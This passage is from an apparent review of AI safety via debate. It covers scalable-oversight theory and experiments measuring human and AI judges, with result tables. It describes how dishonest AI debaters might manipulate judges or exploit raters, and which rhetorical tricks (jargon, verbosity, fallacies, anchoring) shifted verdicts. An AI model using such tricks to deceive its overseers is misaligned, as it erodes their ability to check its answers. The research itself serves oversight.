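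Alice's warning helps only if the judge believes it, and Irving and colleagues note that the warning depends on their safety claims being true. Bob can also accuse Alice of manipulation, so the judge has to tell a justified accusation from an invented one. This is easy when the honest side can point to something the judge can check, such as the factors of 91. It is much harder if the trick resembles Rowhammer, because a true explanation of how the trick works may sound less believable than Bob's denial.

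The strongest AI persuaders so far do not seem to depend on tricks of that kind. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) describes four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, researched them beforehand and could win a £1,000 bonus. The researchers traced the advantage mainly to how quickly the systems supplied large amounts of information. When they limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

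Tom Stafford, a psychologist quoted by Techdirt, considers this good news about human reasonableness because people were responding to facts. It also suggests that limits on length remove much of a strong debater's advantage. But the experiments measured how far people's views moved, not whether they moved towards the truth, and the AI systems had no equally capable opponent to contradict them. The results also don't show what a system would learn to exploit after long training against one particular kind of judge.

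A commenter called William_S replied to Yudkowsky with a tighter restriction, under which the AI system can output only single steps of a mathematical proof and a person checks each step without seeing the earlier ones. William_S would not expect this system to learn to manipulate the person. A harder theorem may need more steps, but the steps need not become more complicated, so the person's task stays the same as the system improves. Debate could work on other questions if someone found a way to divide the arguments about them like this, though William_S said it was hard to know whether that was possible.

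When a judge checks each step in isolation, a debater cannot build trust over many turns or make a weak step look strong by surrounding it with impressive ones. Outside mathematics, though, a step often makes sense only in context. For instance, whether a drug's side effect is serious depends on the illness and the other treatments available. A debater who chooses what context to provide regains some influence over the verdict.

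Isolation also does not correct the judge's mistakes about individual steps, and one such mistake was enough for Alice to win the prime-counting game. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models this difficulty by assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

Another way to limit the search would be to stop improving the system at about human level and then run many copies of it. The commenter Ofer raised this possibility but doubted it would be easy. A network that performs at human level and shares human aims may be a much narrower target for training than one that gets the highest rating by any means, including by breaking the rater.

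### How long the judges have to hold out

In reply, Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky's argument and treated it as a reason to pursue debate. People can reliably evaluate arguments only up to some level of complexity, and Ngo hoped that debate would raise that level. Debate would still fail eventually, but perhaps only after people had used it to find an alignment method that works for stronger systems. Ngo admitted having no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

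If Ngo is right about what debate is for, judges only have to remain reliable until the debaters have helped with the most important work. Ngo lowers the requirement further in the original post, arguing that to prevent an existential catastrophe, reasoning only has to be good enough to detect catastrophes, which should be much easier than finding the truth about every subtle question. That may not help much if the most important work is alignment research, because a proposed training method could have a subtle flaw with catastrophic results, which the judge would have to detect.

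How long debate must work also depends on how hard the remaining problem is, which Yudkowsky and Irving sharply disagree about. They held a 90-minute public debate at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and the LessWrong user gustaf published a written version, *Transcript* (2026). Before discussing scalable oversight in depth, they took turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and showed how much they disagreed by the height of a raised hand. Yudkowsky first said that superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, is probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

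This disagreement affects how much to expect from Ngo's plan. If Yudkowsky is right about the institutions, debate could improve human judgement for several years and still not lead to a solution. If the problem is more tractable, as Irving believes, even a limited period of reliable judging could be valuable.

They also differ over how much anyone can conclude about judges in advance. In a 2021 comment, Yudkowsky treated it as nearly certain, on general grounds, that the human rater would eventually fail. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that debate with people would need extensive testing before anyone could trust it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out part of UK AISI's research agenda, lists "good human input" as one of four things needed for debate to reward the right behaviour. The other three are debate itself, a guarantee that training explores enough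 of the possible strategies, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

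## Measuring how real judges perform

Debate is meant for questions whose answers people cannot check, so nobody can tell whether the judge was right. Experimenters therefore test judges on questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judges. What the results mean depends heavily on which questions and debaters the experimenters choose.

### What a fair test needs

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* sets out conditions for a useful test. The wrong answer has to be plausible, or the honest side will win even with a poor judge. The debaters have to know more than the judge, or the judge wouldn't need them. The full case for the right answer should be too long to fit into the debate, so that a debater can't win by writing out a proof. The judge must also be able to check something. If two debaters have seen the result of a coin toss and the judge has not, one will say heads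 and the other tails, and the judge will have no way to tell who is right.

The debaters also need to be good at lying. An AI system trained to win may lie fluently, but people are often out of practice or reluctant to lie, so a human liar may lose because they lie badly. In the game with the photograph of a cat or dog, a judge can expose a human liar by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details as they can. Tone of voice and slow replies can also reveal a liar, which is one reason to show judges a finished transcript instead of a live debate.

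Irving and Askell found that transcripts have a drawback. In an informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science. One of them was lying, and the layperson judging the debate had little input. The layperson misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest expert didn't know about the misunderstanding, so he or she never corrected it. In a second debate, on another question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it chose the honest expert.

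Irving and Askell want to know whether the winning strategy is honest, which is harder to establish than whether honest debaters usually win. If debaters are recruited at random, honesty may win only because nobody has practised enough to find a lie that works. Irving and Askell therefore propose training the debaters before measuring the judge. This makes experiments expensive, since a new task may need newly trained debaters.

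### Judges with no opinion to overcome

In the first tests with people, two studies published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped participants answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Carro and colleagues note that these debates were short and gave incomplete access to the information.

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates, in which judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. If the two formats were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise only about 4% of the time (p = .04).

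Their design met most of Irving and Askell's conditions. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not. A typical story ran to about 28,000 characters, and a debater could quote at most 250 per turn, so nobody could show the judge the whole text. The software marked genuine quotations, which gave the judge some facts to rely on. Most of the 19 participants had debated competitively, and a leaderboard gave dishonest debaters a reason to try as hard as honest ones.

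The judges were wrong in about two dozen of the 154 debates between people. In a third of these cases, the judge had stopped after the first round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's latest reasoning. Under the original rules for debate, the judge decides only after the debaters have finished. In 46% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8%. Some debates had more than one of these faults. Judges also differed widely in skill, and the better half were each right in at least 90% of their debates.

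This is still the best performance by human judges in any of these experiments, but the task was easy in one respect, because the judges had little reason to have strong feelings about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested judges with strong views.

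### Judges who already hold a view

Belief bias is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. A judge with this bias may accept a poor argument for an answer they already believe and dismiss a good argument for one they don't.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 matters such as vaccines and masks and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers, for instance that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them between rounds. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancy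 sessions.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. Mainstream judges did 15.2 points better in debate than in consultancy, the largest advantage the paper reports, but half of that gap is there because consultancy made them worse. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time. Among sceptical judges, debate's lead over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = .2).

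The table also shows that, before the debate, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the specific claims and sceptical judges about 62%. A person's general outlook on the pandemic was therefore a poor predictor of whether they would get a particular claim wrong, which makes the experiment a weaker test of belief bias than its design suggests.

The judges' confidence in their first answers is more informative. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, three rounds of debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the high-confidence group, though the difference from debate was not significant. But consultants can also persuade judges to abandon right answers. Among all judges who began with high confidence in the right answer, 26.7% abandoned it after consultancy and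 13.1% after debate.

Carro and colleagues designed their experiment to make judges' general beliefs more likely to matter. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and for each topic they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. For example, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to believe that American policy on these aircraft in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The debaters had to argue in line with the general belief behind their assigned statement. About half of the judges held the false general belief, and each judge read only one debate.

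The analysis covered 507 human judgments across the experiments. In the main comparison, judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = .028). With consultancy, accuracy stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

The gain of 16 points is larger than in the COVID-19 study, but accuracy started below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, so about half of the gain could have occurred without anyone learning which statement was true. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate moves people away from false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads them to true ones.

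Carro and colleagues also tested whether debate changed judges' minds more generally. Other judges read a debate on one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy towards supersonic aircraft might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, because the second figure was close to the 57.6% for the statements debated. But the result was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests), and the plausible range for the true figure ran from 49% to 67%, which is consistent with either a substantial transfer or none.

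### Panels of people, and AI judges

Several judges together might avoid mistakes that one would make. Carro and colleagues combined verdicts they had already collected from individual judges into group decisions. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to the votes of confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy they obtained from human judges (p = .028 for both increases). The judges never met as a group, and because these results reuse the individual verdicts, they don't independently confirm the gains by single judges. Voting helps to the extent that judges make different mistakes, since it preserves any mistake that most of them share.

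Other judges read the debate and then discussed it in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. In another condition, each person talked with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within the range of chance.

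In this study, more confident judges were more often correct. Among people who read a debate on the statement they were judging, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. If that held generally, a developer could train only on confident verdicts. But Michael and colleagues found that judges who gave an answer a probability of at least 95% were right only 88% of the time.

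Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, which would have to decide most debates in training, and got mixed results. They first tested the models without giving them any false beliefs.

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
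| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of these models already had the facts, so a debate could add little and gave a skilled liar a chance to mislead them. A direct comparison with the human judges is therefore misleading. People gained more from debate, but every model in the table except Gemma was still more accurate than they were.

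The researchers then instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true, but lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the human judges, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its view if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that kept a false answer may just have been following its assigned role. Rahman and colleagues similarly gave GPT-4o personas based on their human participants' age, politics and beliefs about the pandemic. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human participants and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

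Panels of AI models were vulnerable to conformity. In three-member panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, and discussion among seven of them raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

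### Adding rhetorical tricks

The experiments described so far let the debaters argue as they liked. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026, describes an experiment that added specific tricks to see whether they changed the verdict.

The researchers took four detective stories with known culprits. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original story had been especially likely to blame that person. Each debater recounted some facts, made its case and replied to the other side. The researchers then had an AI model rewrite one side's case and reply using one of four techniques. They did this for both right and wrong debaters to separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the truth. This produced 68 debates, including four unaltered ones.

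In total, 369 people each judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built the argument around facts stated at the start | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as treating two options as the only ones | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
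| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or technical terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Used more words and detail than necessary | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect of the four techniques is statistically significant (p = .002), but none had a significant effect by itself. Only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each technique, too few to reliably detect a shift of this size. The verbose debaters also received an extra supporting reason, so their slightly larger advantage may not have come from length alone.

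Moving a trick from one side to the other changed the verdicts by about twice the 8.6-point shift. The first speaker won 66.9% of the time when using a trick and 49.7% when the opponent used one. But the first speaker did best in the unaltered debates, winning 70.8%. Only 72 people judged those, so this may be chance, but the effect appears when comparing the two altered versions, not when comparing a debater's altered and unaltered arguments.

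The researchers tested each altered debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge shifted in the intended direction and none shifted the other way. They regenerated any debate that failed until it passed. The 8.6-point result therefore applies only to tricks that had already worked on at least one AI judge.

The second limitation matters more for debate as a safety method. The researchers left the opponent's turns unchanged when they altered the argument, so the opponent could never point out that an impressive term meant nothing or that a third explanation existed. Debate depends on such rebuttals. Although two debaters were present, the experiment was closer to a test of consultancy, because it measured how people respond to a trick that nobody exposes. A fair test would let the opponent read the altered argument and answer it.

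Another difficulty is that the judges were barely better than chance, with about 51% of verdicts correct both overall and in the unaltered debates. The judges could not see the story or ask questions, and could check only whether the two accounts agreed. People with so little information may rely on style more than they would if one side could show them a decisive fact. Of the 242 judges who explained their choice, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Physical evidence may have been clearer in the easier stories, so the difference does not prove that telling judges to look for such evidence would make them more accurate.

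The tricks helped whichever side used them. Training would favour false answers only if the lying side benefited more from the tricks or used them more often. A liar with little evidence might well rely more on style, but the experiment does not show whether this would happen, because the researchers decided which side used each trick.

Among those who judged an altered debate, 30% could say afterwards which side had argued in a biased way. They sided with that debater 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But they were no better at finding the culprit, because the debater they distrusted was right half the time. Nearly half of the people who read an unaltered debate also reported bias in it. Judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, the opposite of what Carro and colleagues found.

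Judges were also right more often when the honest debater, who accused the real culprit, spoke first (63%) than when that debater spoke second (41%). Kovařík and Carey suggested that a verdict that depends on speaking order is a sign of an unreliable debate. But the honest debater always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap may exist because the second pair was harder to judge.

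### Trusting an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested a separate danger, that people who know an AI system is usually right will miss its mistakes.

The study's participants were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The subjects were surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually right, and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a last estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

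People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers without doing any research would have done slightly better than either group.

When GPT-4 was wrong, doing their own research made participants more confident in its answer on average. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it, and one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The list of questions did not prevent this, perhaps because too few of its suggestions were helpful. Experts thought only 39% of them would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

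Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, so a participant who became more confident in a single wrong answer may have reasoned well. Suppose that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose one wrong answer in five. By Bayes' rule, someone who finds nothing should move from 75% to 79%. But confidence in the exposed answers would drop to zero, which brings the average for all wrong answers down to 63%. If a reasoner's probabilities are accurate, research cannot raise their average confidence in wrong answers. That average rose in this experiment, so bad luck alone cannot explain the result. The participants overestimated how likely they were to find a mistake, misread what they found, or both.

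This is the clearest departure from ideal Bayesian reasoning in any of these studies, and it favours whatever the model said first. It does not show how people would judge a full debate, because participants had no opponent to find the contradicting evidence for them. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and a weaker model, Recchia and colleagues gave half of the participants a short argument for each answer, with no replies. Those participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest and 75% for the model alone.

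Recchia and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about successful results. A study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people talking with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual knowledge and found that people did best when they asked the model little or nothing. They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy improves the score but detects none of the model's errors on questions the person can't answer, which are the errors scalable oversight is meant to catch.

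### Why the results differ

| Study | Debaters | What judges had to go on | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Experienced people | Verified quotations, questions to the debaters | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited sources, questions to the debaters | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | A finished transcript | 41% | 58% | 49% |
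| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | AI models following a script | A finished transcript | Not measured | 51% | Not tested |

Judges did best when they had facts they could rely on and could question the debaters, and worst when they had only a transcript. This fits the theory, in which a judge settles a large question by checking a small one. A debater's claim that a story contains a certain sentence is weak evidence if the judge can't see the sentence. Irving and Askell's failed trial suggests that questions also help by showing the honest debater what the judge has misunderstood.

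Practice may also have helped. The judges of the short-story debates judged many sessions and learned the right answer after each, while those in the detective experiment had one practice round and those in Carro and colleagues' study read a single debate. The most successful judges also began without an opinion. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives a judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. The confident but mistaken judges in the COVID-19 study fit this pattern.

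The questions also differ in ways that the percentages don't reflect. The detective experiment used the most suspicious innocent person as the alternative to the culprit, while in the COVID-19 study the alternative was that the claim was false. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements without having outside experts verify them, so a few of the supposed errors may not be errors. The debaters' skill also varied, which can change the outcome by itself.

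Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time with human judges, so we can't tell from the table which of them matters most. One experiment could give half the judges in the detective study verified quotations and the other half a plain transcript. If the quotations raised accuracy from 51% to about 84%, the format would be the cause of the poor result, but if accuracy stayed near 51%, the cause would be the judges or the stories.

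### Debaters who never trained on their judges

None of these experiments used debaters that had learned from a long series of human verdicts. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 followed written instructions to argue for a side. The debaters in the detective experiment used tricks the researchers had chosen, and the paper states that the experiment did not test whether such tricks would emerge in training. The human debaters in the short-story experiment came closest, since they competed for months and saw how judges responded, but they were a small group with limited time.

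An experiment of this size could easily miss a rare argument that exploits judges. Rahman and colleagues' 448 debates contained about 2,700 turns by debaters. If such arguments were as rare as the highest-scoring ones in the model based on Yudkowsky's comment, about one in 4,700, the debates would more likely than not contain none. Even if one appeared, it would affect only one verdict and leave the average accuracy almost unchanged.

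Michael and colleagues recognised this problem in their own results. A dishonest strategy that would defeat their judges might exist, and their debaters might have failed to find it or given up too soon. Reading the transcripts could not settle this, because the researchers would have had to think of the strategy themselves and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. They concluded that settling it would require putting much more pressure on the debaters to win, which might become practical only with AI systems that could debate well.

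## Improving the AI reasoners

AI systems that debate well would put more pressure on human judges, but they could also do some of the judges' work. Stronger debaters could explain the truth more clearly and expose more lies, AI assistants could warn judges about mistakes they are likely to make, and AI judges could decide the debates themselves. People who expect better AI to make up for human error may mean any of these, and each requires trusting AI systems with a different part of the decision.

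### Stronger debaters

In nearly half of the short-story debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater did not use important evidence. A stronger debater would use it, and could also explain a difficult point in terms the judge already understood. This would help judges who lack information, or who can follow an explanation they could not have worked out alone. But a stronger debater would also be better at lying, so people would have to trust that the extra skill helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

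Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge could not see the story, and the debaters' quotations from it were verified. The debaters were four language models, the strongest being GPT-4-Turbo. To make a model more persuasive without further training, the researchers had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. They then held a tournament and rated the debaters by their wins and losses, as in chess.

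Debaters won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judges therefore became more accurate as the debaters improved. In consultancy, judges became less accurate, because extra effort at persuasion helped consultants most when they argued for wrong answers.

| Judge | Correct with no help | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
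|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read a transcript, which suggests that verified quotations may matter more than questions when judges mainly lack information.

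These results are encouraging, but the debaters searched very little for arguments that would exploit the judge. In the model based on Yudkowsky's comment, where one argument in 4,700 scores high enough to be seriously misleading, a debater who picks the best of 16 would find one only about once every 300 turns. The models had also been through training that encourages honesty, which may have made them worse at lying. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge sided with consultants about 90% of the time, so the poor results for consultancy partly reflect an unusually gullible judge.

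The hidden story is a further limitation, because a debater can win by showing the judge a sentence from it that the judge has not read, whereas a highly capable AI system may have to explain reasoning that the judge cannot follow. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions. Some sets came with a text that only the debaters could read. The others covered subjects such as mathematics and science, and nothing was hidden from the judge. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four AI models stood in for human judges.

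Debate was better than consultancy overall, but a harder test is whether a judge does better with debate than when answering the question alone.

| AI judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
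| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

When no text was hidden from the judges, only one of the four clearly benefited from debate. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but less so than in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and mainly when a text was hidden. Extra rounds made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the comparison was unfair to debate, because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge arguments.

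They also looked at cases where a debater argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to how people would use debate in training. Judges rejected many more of its wrong answers after debate than after consultancy, but also more of its right ones. This can lower overall accuracy when the model is usually right. On the mathematics, science and similar questions, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. If debate led a judge to catch 15 more of every 100 wrong answers and reject 5 more of every 100 right ones, the judge would make about 2 more mistakes per 100 questions. Debate might still give better training feedback, since approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

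### Judges who can see everything

The models in those two experiments are now far out of date. Elasky and colleagues returned in 2026 to questions where the judge has all the information. Their paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and their blog post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe the same study, so they are not independent evidence. The paper covers programming problems and logic puzzles, and a June revision of the post added mathematics.

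The critic in this study is as strong as the model that proposes the solution, and it is free to agree or disagree. The two argue for their positions over two rounds, and then the weaker model gives its verdict. In the consultancy version, there is no critic, and the proposer defends its own solution. Neither version requires a model to argue for an answer it judges to be wrong.

The judges' scores are macro-F1 scores, which average how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 61% of the solutions were correct, a judge who accepted all of them would be right 61% of the time but score only 38 out of 100.

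| Task | Debater → judge | Judge sees only the solution | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
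| Programming | gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first five rows as successes because debate beat consultancy. The fifth is doubtful, since the gpt-oss judge did just as well with the solution alone as with debate, which only restored the performance lost under consultancy. In the other four, debate also beat the solution alone, by 5 to 19 points. The gains over consultancy are smaller in plain accuracy, at about 11 percentage points on the logic puzzles, 8 on programming and 2.5 on mathematics.

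On the logic puzzles and the programming problems, the judges that benefited accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones, a better trade-off than Kenton and colleagues found. On the programming problems, using two consultants instead of one did not produce the same improvement, so the improvement seems to have required criticism, not just more text.

Two judges fell short of the capability threshold that the blog post describes. Qwen3-4B, the weakest, did not improve significantly on either task, and gpt-oss-20B did not improve on programming. To find out why, the researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the programming problem itself in 67–82% of them. With a critic, the figure fell to 16–31%, because the judge mostly summarised what each side had said. Qwen3-4B's figure fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.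 When these judges did check an argument, they often made elementary arithmetic mistakes.

In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the successful judges nearly always did their own checking. But they may have relied on the critic more than this suggests. Qwen3.5-35B classified 87.5% of programming solutions correctly when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap exists because critics make more mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement came from judges accepting the verdict of a more capable critic.

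That works as long as the critic is honest. These critics had no reason to mislead anyone, and a judge that defers to an honest critic may also defer to a dishonest one. A commenter on the post objected that the method was a more elaborate way of grading answers, not adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to test zero-sum debate in training.

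The exchange between the two sides also added very little to the untrained critic's opening objection. When the researchers removed everything after that opening statement, the successful judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Later rounds may matter more in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened judge benefited from an extra round.

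### Warning the judge

A critic points out mistakes in an answer. An AI assistant could also point out mistakes the judge is about to make, such as accepting an argument because they like its conclusion. This would address biases people do not notice in themselves.

Irving and Askell expected debaters to do some of this. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* they discuss an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés under white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The names changed how often employers replied, even on otherwise identical résumés. Irving and Askell suggest adding a short debate about whether to call the applicant. A debater who used the name as an argument might sound obviously racist, and some judges would then reject a bias they might otherwise have acted on without noticing.

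A warning helps only if the judge responds well to it. In a 2018 talk, Askell imagined Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists known for their work on cognitive biases, telling someone that a bias had affected their decision. A sufficiently rational person would correct it, but someone less rational might respond better to appeals to their worst instincts, and the AI system would learn to make those appeals instead.

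The evidence so far on warnings and similar help for judges is discouraging. In the detective-story experiment, judges who noticed that one side was arguing in a biased way trusted that side less but were no better at finding the culprit. In Recchia and colleagues' study, a list of suggested questions from GPT-4 did not help participants catch its errors. They also cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) review of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. When the people were better at the task than the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, which is the situation debate is meant for, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own.

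*Can we trust the judge* proposes that a third AI system warn the judge about misleading claims, an idea nobody has yet tested. The system would learn from psychology experiments which kinds of claims mislead people, and give each claim in the debate a risk score. If the score passed a threshold, the system would either hide the claim from the judge or show it with a warning and ask the judge to reconsider. The proposal's author doubts whether a model trained on laboratory tasks could recognise manipulation in free-flowing arguments, and expects it to miss some tricks and raise false alarms.

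The proposal does include a useful way to tell whether warnings work. It measures a judge's ability to distinguish true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones has a d′ of 0.84. If warnings reduce these figures to 60% and 28%, the judge believes far fewer false claims, but d′ is still 0.84 because the judge has become more suspicious of all claims and no better at telling true ones from false ones.

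An assistant can also strongly influence the verdict. If it wrongly flags an honest debater's best argument, the judge may disregard that argument, and if it hides the argument, the judge never sees it. A developer would need to know that the assistant was honest as well as perceptive.

### Advisers who settle their own disagreement

Another approach is to leave less for the judge to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two opponents with two advisers who try to find the truth together. The advisers begin with different answers. In each round, they identify the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed premise or step of reasoning, then either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then gives a verdict.

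The researchers tested the method on 620 very difficult academic questions where exactly one of the two advisers started with the right answer. The judges were two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| What the judge had | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from two advisers | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the advisers tried to agree | 62.1% |

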